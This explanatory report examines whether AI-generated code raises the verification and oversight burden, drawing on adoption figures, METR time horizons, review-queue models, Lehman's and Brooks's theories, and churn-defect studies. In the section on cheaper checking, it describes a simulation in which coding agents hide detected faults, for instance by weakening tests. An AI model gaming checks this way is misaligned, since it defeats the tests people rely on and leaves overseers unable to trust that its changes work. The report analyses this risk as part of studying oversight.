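# Does AI-generated code make software harder to verify and oversee?

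## How software is checked, and how much of it AI now writes

AI-generated code is code that a language model writes from a plain-language description or from the surrounding code. A few years ago, these models mostly finished lines that a programmer had begun. As of late 2026, they take on whole tasks, and at some leading AI companies they write most of the new code. People are still responsible for what that code does when it runs a payroll or a power grid, so they need a way to know that it works.

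Verification means establishing that software does what it is supposed to do, by reading it, testing it, analysing it automatically or proving things about it. The verification burden is the total human and machine effort needed to reach a given level of confidence in a body of code. Oversight is broader and depends more on people. It requires that those responsible for a system know what it does, can stop or change it, and can answer for it. A program can pass every test its owners run even if nobody meets these requirements.

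### One change, from request to production

Take an online shop that charges 4.90 euros for delivery. The manager wants larger orders to ship free and writes down the rule: orders of 50 euros or more pay nothing for delivery. That sentence is a specification, a statement of what the program must do, against which somebody can later check it. A programmer, or an AI, turns it into code:

```python
def delivery_fee(order):
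    if order.total > 50:
        return 0
    return 4.90
```

The two middle lines are new, and they contain a mistake. The sign `>` means "more than", so a customer whose order is exactly 50 euros still pays. The specification also leaves open whether the total is calculated before or after a discount voucher.

The programmer records the change as a commit, one entry in the project's history. Churn is the amount of code that people add, change or delete over a period. This commit adds two lines of churn, which in a file of 40 lines is a relative churn of 5 percent. It also makes the code slightly more complex by a common measure, the number of independent paths through a function. This function went from one path to two, and each needs its own test. Suppose the programmer also types the number 50 into the banner on the checkout page and again into the refund code. The code works today,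 but when the shop raises the threshold to 60, somebody has to find all three places. Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut like this creates for later. The repetition is a code smell, a pattern that is not itself a fault but tends to make code harder to maintain.

Automated tests, which usually come next, are small programs that call the new code with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Tests with 60-euro and 20-euro orders both pass. Only a test with an order of exactly 50 euros exposes the error, and somebody has to think of it. Tests are very good at catching the same mistake if a later change brings it back. They miss errors on inputs that nobody tried and any misreading that the test shares with the code, which is a real possibility when one AI writes both.

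Static analysis inspects the code without running it and reports suspicious patterns. It has no access to the shop's rule, so it misses the wrong sign. It is better at catching slips that are visible in the code. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, give an example from librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The script failed when it ran, and the fault stayed in the repository for over three weeks before a maintainer fixed it. Common analysis tools can find an undefined name in seconds, if somebody runs them and reads the output.

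Their warnings also need interpretation. In another example from Liu and colleagues, Copilot wrote a system command in a style that lets an attacker inject commands if user input ever reaches it. The command was a fixed piece of text, so the warning marked a bad habit more than an exploitable flaw. Someone has to check where the input comes from to tell the two apart.

The programmer then opens a pull request, which proposes merging the change into the shared code, and a colleague reviews it. In this step, called code review, the colleague can ask whether the change is a good idea at all and how it handles vouchers, such as whether the refund code will now pay back a delivery fee that the customer never paid. The earlier steps are unlikely to raise either question. But review depends on the reviewer's attention, and the reviewer mostly sees the lines that changed, without the code elsewhere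 that depends on them. A reviewer will read a two-line change properly but may only skim a change of two thousand lines. Review is also where company data show the strain of AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that review times rise when firms adopt coding agents.

After approval, the change is merged. The merging tool detects when two people have edited the same lines, but not when edits in different files contradict each other, so many teams run the whole test suite again on the combined code.

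A careful team then releases in stages, sending the new version to perhaps one customer in a hundred. This catches crashes and slowdowns that only real traffic produces, and limits how many people they affect. Rare cases still slip past, and an order of exactly 50 euros may well be one. After the release, the team monitors the running system by measuring it continuously. An alarm sounds if the checkout fails, but not if a customer pays 4.90 euros too much, because every figure on the dashboard looks normal. The team may only learn of the error when a customer complains.

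The last resort is a revert, a later change that undoes the earlier one. A revert is quick, but it repairs only the code. It doesn't refund the customers who overpaid, and if other code has come to rely on the change, the revert breaks that code. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification, could have settled the 50-euro case before release, though someone would still have had to decide about the vouchers.

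### Completion tools and coding agents

Most of these steps work the same way whoever wrote the code. During writing and review, however, a person who knows what the shop wants looks at the change, and AI tools differ greatly in how much of that human attention remains.

A line-completion tool suggests the next few words or lines as the programmer types. The programmer accepts, edits or ignores each suggestion, and so has at least glanced at every suggestion that goes into the code. A coding agent instead takes a task, edits the files, runs the tests and submits a finished change. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company copied short snippets from chatbots into their editors from 2023 to 2025, agents began to write and edit entire files in 2025 and 2026, and agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

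When an agent writes code, the pull request may be the first time a human reads it. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports Amazon chief technology officer Werner Vogels's explanation that people come to understand code by writing it, so when a machine writes it, they have to rebuild that understanding during review. Vogels calls the resulting backlog "verification debt".

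### How much of the code AI writes

The highest figures come from the companies that build the models. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code entering the company's production codebase. The share was in the low single digits in February 2025, when Anthropic launched its agent Claude Code. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share of the company's new code at 75 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. Google's figure covers code that AI generates and engineers then approve. In 2025, Google and Microsoft had each put the share at somewhat more than 20 percent.

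These are companies' counts of their own code. Both firms sell the tools and have reason to favor a large number, but they also have records that no outside survey has. The counts cover code, which is narrower than work. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The two Anthropic figures measure different things in different months, so they can be compared only roughly, but the gap between them suggests that people there still direct much of the work even when they no longer type the code.

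Figures for the rest of the industry come from surveys. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 professionals who write code or manage those who do. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they committed in 2025, and they expected that share to reach 65 percent by 2027. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put the AI-generated share of new code at 47 percent and found that 90 percent of developers use coding agents every week.

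Those percentages look more precise than they are. "Significantly assisted" can include a function that a programmer wrote and an AI tidied up. An average over respondents also gives someone who commits ten lines a week the same weight as someone who commits ten thousand. Liu and colleagues instead search public code for marks that AI tools leave in a project's history, such as a bot's account name or a line that credits the tool as co-author. These marks are good evidence of AI use, but a programmer who pastes code from a chat window leaves none, so the method can only give a minimum. EconoTimes concludes that the share across the whole industry remains unmeasured, which seems right. The numbers do support a share of roughly three quarters or more at Anthropic and Google, and less than half among developers who answer surveys. The two company figures date from the spring and were climbing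 steeply, so the current ones are probably higher.

### How long a task AI can finish

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how large a task an AI can complete alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with the 50-percent time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced. It is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

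*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do each task as fast as they can, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simple form, the chance is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the human time at which the chance is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human would.

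In August 2025, METR measured a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled every four months in the original measurements, and some capabilities still grow exponentially in the update, though models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

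The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as one person's time differs from another's.

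A larger doubt is whether the horizon carries over to ordinary work. METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and it suggests comparing a model with a new hire or a contractor who has never seen the project. Models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. OpenAI has also reported, according to Newsroom America, that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80 percent success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimates are extrapolated from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratios deserve little trust, but the direction agrees with what METR and OpenAI found.

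Most of METR's tasks come with a way to check whether the model has succeeded, but a long change to a hospital's record system can be checked only against whatever tests the hospital already has. A person has to judge anything those tests don't cover.

### Four questions in one

"Harder to verify and oversee" is too broad to measure as a single claim because it combines four questions that could have different answers.

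1. How much code arrives?
2. How faulty is each unit of it?
3. How costly is each unit to check?
4. Does anyone understand the whole?

Volume is the easiest measure, counted in lines, commits or pull requests per month. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In one public Anthropic project, a compiler for the language C, Liu and colleagues found 3,957 commits by Claude and nearly 500,000 added lines within a few weeks, and thought it unlikely that people had thoroughly reviewed it all. Where the code is used matters as much as its volume, because not every line adds a burden. Christian Kästner, a professor of software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told LeadDev that much of the extra output is disposable dashboards and one-off scripts that nobody would have bothered to write before.

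Defect density, the number of known faults per thousand lines of code, is the usual measure of how faulty software is. Code that nobody examines has very few known faults, so a low density doesn't necessarily mean the code is sound. The work of checking is measured by reviewers' hours, rounds of revision and the computing time tests use. When nobody has recorded the hours, code complexity is a rough substitute.

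The number of faults that reach users depends on how much code a team produces, how many faults it has per line, and what share of them the team's checks catch. Suppose the checks catch 90 percent of faults and the team's output triples, with as many faults per line as before. To keep the same number of faults from reaching users, the checks now have to catch almost 97 percent. If the new code has a third as many faults per line, the checks can stay as they are. We can therefore conclude very little from a finding about faults per line without also knowing how much code is produced.

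Understanding is the hardest to measure. Researchers can ask whether a team can explain why a piece of code is the way it is, or predict what a change would break. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, uses the term "cognitive debt" for what builds up in developers' heads when they cannot, as distinct from technical debt, which is in the code. Justin Megawarne, who runs a software consultancy, told LeadDev that most people did not understand their codebases before AI either, and that AI only makes an old problem worse by producing more code faster. If he is right, a study that finds gaps in understanding in 2026 shows little about AI's effect unless it compares them with the gaps teams already had in 2020.

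## The theoretical case that cheap code is harder to check, and the case against it

Software engineers had theories about what makes code hard to check long before AI wrote code. Some are simple arithmetic, and others came from IBM's trouble with its operating systems in the 1960s. The theories lead to different conclusions about AI-generated code, and much of the disagreement is about whether anyone has a specification to check the code against.

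### How many faults get through

If faults are counted per change instead of per line, the number that reach users is the number of changes, times the average number of faults in each, times the share that checks miss. A team that makes 100 changes a month with 0.2 faults in each produces 20 faults, and if its checks catch 60 percent, 8 reach users. If AI raises output to 136 changes of the same quality, the team produces 27.2 faults, and its checks have to catch about 71 percent to let through no more than 8. If the checks still catch only 60 percent, the code has to improve to about 0.147 faults per change.

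This treats the three quantities as independent, but they probably aren't. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulates a software team in which longer changes contain more faults and reviewers find a smaller share of them. In the simulation, a reviewer is half as likely to notice any given fault in a 400-line change as in a 100-line change. AI-written changes are 50 percent longer and have 35 percent more faults per line. Reviewers are also a fifth less likely to notice each fault in them, because the code looks clean.

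With those settings, a 100-line change by a person starts with 0.3 faults on average, of which 0.088 remain after review and a mediocre test suite. The 150-line AI version starts with 0.61, of which 0.211 remain, 2.4 times as many as in the human version. Even if AI code had 20 percent fewer faults per line than human code, the most favorable value Alenezi tried, 1.4 times as many faults would remain in the AI version, because it is longer and reviewers miss more of its faults. Alenezi acknowledges that nobody has measured these settings directly, and the calculation mainly shows how a few modest penalties multiply.

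The arithmetic also works only if someone has decided what counts as a fault. The online shop's manager never decided whether the 50 euros apply before or after a voucher, so neither reading counts as a fault. More code tends to raise more of these undecided cases, and none of the three numbers includes them.

### Review as a queue

Review delays can also grow much faster than the number of changes to review. Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day and receives 7. In the simplest queue model, the mean time from submission to the end of review is 1 / (capacity − arrivals), which here is a third of a day. If arrivals rise by 35 percent, to 9.45 a day, the mean time becomes 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8 days. At 10 arrivals a day, the formula has no finite answer, and the backlog keeps growing.

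The delay grows so steeply because reviewers cannot save idle time for later. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten in the morning can't use that hour to review the six changes that arrive at noon, and a busier team has fewer gaps in which to catch up.

The formula assumes that changes arrive randomly and independently, that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that the team works like a single reviewer who takes changes in order. It also assumes that the arrival and review rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. Real teams break all of these assumptions. When agents submit changes in bursts, waits are longer than the formula predicts. But programmers who see a backlog can stop writing and start reviewing, which is probably why few teams stay at 95 percent of capacity for months.

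Alenezi's simulation drops several of these simplifications and still shows the same sharp rise in delays. In a team with two reviewers, the mean wait for review rose from 2.8 hours when AI wrote three quarters of the changes to 72 hours when it wrote all of them. A better-equipped team with four reviewers, where AI wrote three quarters of the changes, got its changes to users 13 percent sooner than it did without AI. The simulation assumes that developers always have more to build, so any time AI saves them leads to more changes to review.

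Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, look at a different problem, which is that AI makes the work less predictable. In their model, the mean wait before anyone starts on a task is

wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × s

where u is the share of the team's capacity in use, s is the mean human time per task, and v measures how much that time varies (the variance divided by the square of the mean). Most AI drafts need only a short check, but a few pass it with an error inside and come back later as long repairs. In their example, a manual task takes about an hour. An AI-assisted one takes half an hour of review plus, in 15 percent of cases, a repair, for a mean of 0.85 hours.

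So AI saves time on the average task. Yet when one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives a mean wait of 0.71 hours with AI and 0.55 hours without, because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. When nine tasks arrive every ten hours, AI shortens the mean wait from 5 hours to 3.1. A team close to overload therefore gains the most if the number of tasks stays the same, but it probably won't, because AI makes code easier to produce. If a team goes from 0.7 manual tasks an hour to 0.945 AI-assisted ones, again 35 percent more, the mean wait triples from 1.3 to 3.9 hours.

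Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how a sensible reviewer would respond to congestion. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so the reviewer should skip any draft whose chance of containing an error is below some threshold, which rises as the reviewer's time becomes scarcer. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from 11 to 33 percent, so the reviewer approves a draft with a 30 percent chance of an error without reading it. This worries me more as a link between the two arguments so far than as a description of any one reviewer.

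As the number of changes grows and the review queue lengthens, reviewers miss a larger share of the faults. A manager can see the backlog but can't tell from an approval whether the review was careful.

Incentives also favor releasing unchecked code. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, firms will deploy unverified work. In shared projects, the checking is often left to someone else. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes a contributor who submits AI code without checking it and gets the credit, while a reviewer does the checking. If review is the bottleneck, the amount of finished software should also rise less than the amount of code. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites an estimate by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI tools, including autonomous agents, raised developers' commits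 by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. That is consistent with a bottleneck, though teams may also have had no reason to release more often.

### Lehman's laws

In 1968, IBM asked the engineer Meir Lehman to find out how its programmers worked. Godfrey and German write in *On the Evolution of Lehman's Laws* that he noticed the programmers were writing more lines a day and passing more tests while losing sight of the product as a whole. He and his colleague Laszlo Belady then studied the growth of IBM's operating system OS/360. From 1974 to 1996, Lehman turned what he had learned into eight "laws of software evolution".

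The laws apply only to E-type programs, one of his three classes. An S-type program, such as one that places eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, has a complete and fixed specification, so people can prove it right or wrong. A P-type program tackles a problem that people can state precisely but can solve only approximately, such as choosing a good chess move. An E-type program is part of some human activity, like a payroll or an online shop, and using it changes that activity. For example, once a shop ships orders of 50 euros free, some customers will add a pair of socks to reach 50 and then send the socks back, so the shop needs a new rule about returns.

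Lehman's first law is that people must keep adapting an E-type program or it becomes less and less satisfactory. The second is that its complexity increases "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it." Lehman explains in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* that as programmers make one change after another, the dependencies between parts multiply without a plan. Cleaning up the code takes effort away from new features, but not cleaning it up makes every new feature harder to add, so the program's growth slows either way.

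His fifth law, the conservation of familiarity, is the most relevant to AI. It says that the amount of new material in each release stays roughly constant because everyone involved has to learn what has changed. Lehman suspected that releases above certain critical sizes cause trouble. AI lets a team write more code but does little to help its members absorb it.

It is doubtful that these are really laws. Lehman had data from about five systems, with about twenty data points at most, which critics said was too little for statistical significance. He answered that he had never claimed to derive the laws statistically and that they were an emerging theory. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) later compared nine sets of results on open-source software. All nine supported continuing change and continuing growth. Eight counted against increasing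 complexity, at least in part, and most also counted against the law of familiarity.

Much of that negative evidence is indirect. Several of the researchers measured only size, reasoning that rising complexity should slow a project's growth, and found that growth in Linux and other large projects was accelerating. Lehman called Linux an anomaly and objected to counting lines of code instead of modules. Israeli and Feitelson, whose work the review covers, did measure complexity in Linux and found that the average function was getting simpler. Average complexity fell because developers kept adding small functions, which also increased the number of functions to know about.

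The second law is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always say of a tidy project that someone must have tidied it. It is better to read the law as a warning about a problem that can be avoided, since an agent can clean up code as well as add to it. Whether heavily changed code has more faults is a separate question, which researchers have tested on human-written software.

### Brooks on essential and accidental complexity

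In *No Silver Bullet*, Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, divided the difficulties of software into accidental ones, which come from tools such as a clumsy programming language or a slow computer, and essential ones, which belong to the task itself. A shop's software, for example, has to charge the right amount for every combination of order, voucher and return, and no programming language removes those combinations.

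In 1986, Brooks argued that better ways of expressing a program could bring a tenfold gain only if expressing it took nine tenths of the work, which he doubted. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at about 25 to 35 percent of software work. If the figure is 30 percent, a tool that made writing and testing instant would raise output by at most 43 percent, if the other work took as long as before.

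For the same reason, Brooks expected little from AI. He was thinking of tools that help people express a design, but today's agents also make design decisions, such as what happens when a payment fails halfway through, so his forecast doesn't apply to them. The distinction between expressing a design and deciding on one is still useful for checking, because a reviewer has to know what the business needs to judge the agent's decisions, even when the code is cheap to produce.

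Brooks also thought that complexity grows "much more than linearly" with size, because the parts of a program interact. A program with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might affect each other, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. If every pair needed a check, ten times as much code would take about a hundred times as much checking.

Good design keeps most parts from interacting. If the 100 parts are split into ten groups of ten, and each group interacts with the others only through one narrow interface, the number of pairs falls to 495, with 45 inside each group and 45 between groups. Godfrey and German give the example of device drivers, the code that operates printers, disks and other hardware, which makes up more than 60 percent of the Linux kernel's source code. Drivers communicate with the rest of the kernel through a fairly narrow interface and mostly don't interact with each other, so a new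 one adds many lines and few interactions. AI's effect on the work of checking therefore depends a great deal on whether agents keep to such boundaries. An interface is itself a small specification, and a reviewer can rely on it only if it states how each side must behave toward the other.

### When checking is easier than producing

For many problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to check them is quick. Sorting a million names takes roughly 20 million comparisons with a good general method, and confirming that they are in order takes just under a million. If software were like this, AI-generated code would be nearly all benefit, because people could have an AI make as many attempts as needed and keep whatever passed.

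The sorting example also shows that the argument needs a complete specification. A program that returned an empty list would pass the check on order, so the specification must also require that the output contain the same names as the input. A check of both conditions can run every time the program does, so nobody has to trust or even read the sorting code. Proving in advance that a program will be right for every possible input is harder, and no general procedure can do it for all programs.

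Sorting is an S-type problem. Godfrey and German write that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wanted programmers to begin every program with a precise specification and derive the code from it step by step. Lehman saw the value of this but thought it impractical for the industrial software he had studied. For an E-type program, much of the checking is finding out what people want. Brooks similarly argued that formal verification, even with a perfect proof, establishes only that a program meets its specification, and he considered arriving at a complete and consistent specification the hardest part of the job.

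A second weakness is that reviewers can fall behind if code arrives faster than they can check it, even if checking is no harder than before and a person can read code faster than they can write it. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, observes that a senior engineer used to be able to review code faster than a junior engineer could write it. With AI, the junior engineer can generate code faster than the senior engineer can review it.

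### Cheaper checking

AI can do some of the checking too. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) points out that an AI reviewer costs almost nothing per extra pull request, handles many at once and responds within seconds or minutes. In the queue example, raising review capacity by about 25 percent, from 10 to 12.45 changes a day, is enough to cancel the effect of 35 percent more arrivals on the delay. If capacity rises by the full 35 percent, the delay falls below its original level.

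The calculation for faults that escape review is just as encouraging. If people still catch 60 percent of the faults in 136 changes, about 11 remain. An AI reviewer that caught 26 percent of those would bring the number back to 8. That rate is modest, but it applies only to faults that people have already missed. An AI reviewer that finds the same obvious errors as people do may score well overall and still contribute very little.

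The reviewer also has to be independent of the author. Bhati asks what independent evidence is left when one model writes a change and another approves it. Both models might apply "orders of 50 euros or more" to the total before the voucher when the manager meant the total after it. In that case, their agreement is not evidence that the change is correct. A written specification that defines which total counts gives the second model something to check against besides its own guess.

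Agents can also damage the checks. In Alenezi's simulation, an agent that repairs a failing change has an assumed 15 percent chance of hiding each fault the tests have detected, for example by weakening a test. For the team with weak tests, agents that wrote tests, repaired changes and helped with releases lowered the share of releases that failed from 23.5 to 16.7 percent, mostly because the team released smaller batches more often. For the team with strong tests, escaped faults per change rose from 0.026 to 0.036, because strong tests catch more faults and so give the agent more to hide. This harm disappears if agents hide faults rarely enough.

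Better automated checks may also gradually weaken people's ability to catch errors themselves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organization that chooses how much human checking skill to maintain. When its routine automated checks improve, its expected costs fall, but it also invests less in skill, so its people may catch fewer errors if the automated checker stops working. This choice is sensible given the organization's own costs, but the public might not make the same choice for a power grid.

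### Rewriting code instead of maintaining it

If code is easy to produce, people may not need to keep it. Under the 1978 wording of Lehman's first law, a program keeps changing until replacing it becomes more cost effective. Treude (2026), in *Disposable Implementations*, asks what happens when coding agents make replacement worthwhile so early that it becomes routine. A team would keep its requirements, tests and design decisions, and have agents rewrite the program from scratch when the team needed something new, which could also remove years of technical debt.

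A milder version is to have agents simplify existing code. Treude cites an informal experiment by Edwards-Alexander, who reorganized a 17,000-line file that agents had written. The AI then had to process 83 percent less input text to make the same later change. The experiment covered only one file, and the amount of text an AI processes is a rough stand-in for human effort, but the result suggests that Lehman's work of reducing complexity can soon save more effort than it takes.

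Complete replacement has worked at least once on a large scale. In a project that Treude describes, agents replaced 86 interdependent services, about half a million lines of code, with a single new program. The team used the old code, bugs included, as the specification and ran the same tests against both versions. It had discarded the first set of AI-written tests because they checked nothing. This approach is practical, but it works only while the old code is available to copy.

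Old code often contains knowledge that exists nowhere else. Treude imagines a payment service whose programmers added a safeguard after an incident, without documenting or testing it. An agent that rebuilds the service from the written requirements leaves the safeguard out. The new version passes every test, and the team learns about the omission when the incident recurs.

The remedy is to write more down, but that adds work. In another experiment that Treude reports, Bartz-Beielstein deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from records of its purpose, design decisions and required behavior. All three versions passed all 37 evaluations. The records came to 805 lines, more than three times the length of the module, and somebody has to keep them correct. Osmani argues more generally that a specification detailed enough to describe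 a program fully is more or less the program, written in a language that no computer can run. The ratio may well be lower for larger modules, but one experiment on one small module can't settle that. Still, a team that rewrites its code every month without maintaining such records has to rediscover each time what the last version got right.

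## What research on human-written software shows about change, complexity and faults

Version-control systems record who changed which lines of a program and when, and bug trackers record the faults that people later found in it. Researchers can combine these records to test whether the parts of a program that change most also have the most faults. Most of this research was done between 2000 and 2016, when people wrote nearly all code, and it covers large systems such as Windows, Firefox and telephone exchange software.

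### Churn in Windows Server 2003

*Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (Nagappan and Ball, 2005) compared Microsoft's operating system Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack, a bundle of updates. The code had 45 million lines in 96,189 files, which compile into 2,465 binaries, the program files that a computer runs. Nagappan and Ball measured churn per binary because Microsoft counted defects per binary.

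In one study, absolute counts, such as the number of lines changed and the number of edits, together explained 5 percent of the variation in defect density. Eight measures of relative churn, calculated by dividing the counts by each other and by the size of the binary, explained 81 percent.

To illustrate the measures, suppose that after a few weeks' work the online shop's checkout has 2,000 lines in 4 files. Programmers added or changed 300 lines and deleted 100, for a total of 400. They did this in 12 changes to 3 of the files, and had each of those files open for editing for two weeks. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation that Nagappan and Ball found between each measure and defect density in Windows. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the binaries by the measure and by defect density gives the same order.

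| Measure | Value for the checkout | Correlation with defect density |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added or changed / total lines | 300 / 2,000 = 15% | 0.88 |
| Lines deleted / total lines | 100 / 2,000 = 5% | 0.80 |
| Files changed / all files | 3 / 4 = 75% | 0.87 |
| Changes / files changed | 12 / 3 = 4 | 0.29 |
| Weeks of editing / all files | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Lines worked on / weeks of editing | 400 / 6 = 67 | 0.37 |
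| Lines added or changed / lines deleted | 300 / 100 = 3 | 0.29 |
| Lines worked on / changes | 400 / 12 = 33 | 0.26 |

Some of the measures are included to catch errors in the others. For example, if a programmer opens a file and then goes on holiday for two weeks, the recorded editing time is two weeks too long, but a suspiciously low number of lines per week signals the error.

Nagappan and Ball fitted their model to a random two thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest. The predicted and actual defect densities had a rank correlation of 0.93, and three more random splits gave correlations between 0.89 and 0.93. These correlations are high, but the binaries in both groups came from the same release of the same product. A manager would want predictions for the next release, which are harder to make.

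Relative churn, the number of changed lines divided by a component's length, has an advantage over absolute churn because 300 changed lines are a substantial rewrite of a small component but a minor edit to a large one. Part of that advantage may be arithmetic, however. For example, two binaries might each have 100 changed lines and 2 defects, but one is 1,000 lines long and the other 10,000. The shorter one has relative churn of 10 percent and 2 defects per thousand lines, and the longer one has 1 percent and 0.2. Both measures are ten times higher in the shorter binary only because both are divided by length.

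This can't explain everything, because the share of files changed doesn't involve the number of lines and still had a correlation of 0.87, though binaries with few lines also tend to have few files. But the contrast between 5 and 81 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the absolute counts were used to predict a density. They predict the number of faults much better, as a study of telephone software had already found.

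### Decay in telephone switching software

Almost all the programmers who maintained the software of a large telephone switch thought it was getting harder to change. In *Does Code Decay?* (2001), Eick, Graves and colleagues checked this against fifteen years of records. The system had about 100 million lines of code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it. Eick and colleagues call code decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, in cost, time or the quality of the result. Decay is difficult to measure because some code is hard to change for good reasons, so they mostly looked for its symptoms.

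One symptom is that changes spread across files. In a well-divided program, a programmer can usually make a change in one place. In the part of the system that Eick and colleagues examined, the chance that a change touched more than one file rose from under 2 percent in 1989 to over 5 percent in 1996. The boundaries between modules (groups of related files) also weakened. In 1988 there were two clusters of modules. Programmers often changed modules in the same cluster together, but rarely changed modules from both clusters together. A year later the clusters had mostly merged, and by 1996 they were no longer visible.

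New requirements probably contributed a lot to this. The original designers had assumed, for example, that a subscriber's telephone stays in one place. Mobile phones made that assumption false, and a change that violates the original design tends to make later changes harder too.

There is less evidence about how much effort changes take. Eick and colleagues had working hours for only 54 features. Features that required changes to more files took more effort, but the model explained just 38 percent of the variation. Features with more edits also appeared to be easier to build, an odd result that they traced to about five features.

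They concluded that the code was decaying, but that "evidence of dramatic, widespread decay is lacking". Developers could still add features to a successful fifteen-year-old product, and some of the spread in changes may simply reflect its growth. This is much milder than one might expect from Lehman's second law.

Several of the same researchers also studied where the faults occurred. Graves, Karr and colleagues, in *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (2000), took 80 modules with 1.5 million lines between them. They used only records up to the end of March 1994 to predict how many faults people would report in each module over the next two years. For modules that belonged to both the American and the international version of the product, one of their models was

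faults = 19.1 × c^1.05

where c is the number of past changes in thousands. A module with 5,000 past changes should therefore have about 104 faults. The exponent is so close to 1 that the number of faults is practically proportional to the number of changes. A module with twice as many past changes had about twice as many faults, not three or four times as many. So these data support the simple view that more changes bring more faults, but give no sign that each change becomes riskier as changes pile up.

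Graves and colleagues found that a module's length didn't help predict its faults once they knew how often it had changed, but the age of its code did. A module whose code was on average a year older had about two thirds as many faults as a similar module with the same number of changes.

Their best model gives each past change its own weight and adds them up:

fault potential = sum of e^(−0.75 × age) × log(lines changed)

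Age is in years and the logarithm is natural. A change from a year ago counts a little less than half as much as one from today. Because of the logarithm, large changes count more than small ones, but not in proportion to their size. For example, a 200-line change has a weight of 5.3 and a 20-line change has a weight of 3.0.

The weights depend heavily on the period analysed. When Graves and colleagues repeated the analysis for a single year in the middle of the two-year period, the best value was 12 instead of 0.75. A three-month-old change counts 83 percent as much as yesterday's at 0.75, but 5 percent as much at 12. Graves and colleagues called this difference troubling, and it means the value can't be read as the speed at which people find and fix bugs. In both periods, recent change still predicted faults better than length did.

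Graves and Mockus (1998), in *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases*, estimated that fixing a fault takes about 80 percent more effort than making an addition of similar size. Line counts therefore understate the work of a team that spends much of its time fixing faults.

### Security holes in Firefox and Linux

Vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can exploit, are much rarer than ordinary faults. In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (2011), Shin, Meneely and colleagues tested whether a project's records can be used to find the files that contain vulnerabilities. They studied 34 releases of the Firefox browser, each with more than 10,000 files, and one version of the Linux kernel, with 13,568 files and 258 known vulnerabilities. They collected 28 measures of complexity, churn and developer activity for each file, such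 as how many people had worked on it. In both projects, at least 24 of the 28 measures differed between vulnerable files and the rest in the direction they expected.

A difference between averages is not enough to give a useful warning. Fewer than 1.4 percent of the files had a known vulnerability. The models that combined all three groups of measures found over 80 percent of these files and wrongly flagged less than 25 percent of the others. But in one Firefox release, the model flagged about 2,640 of 11,000 files, and at least 19 in every 20 flagged files had no known vulnerability.

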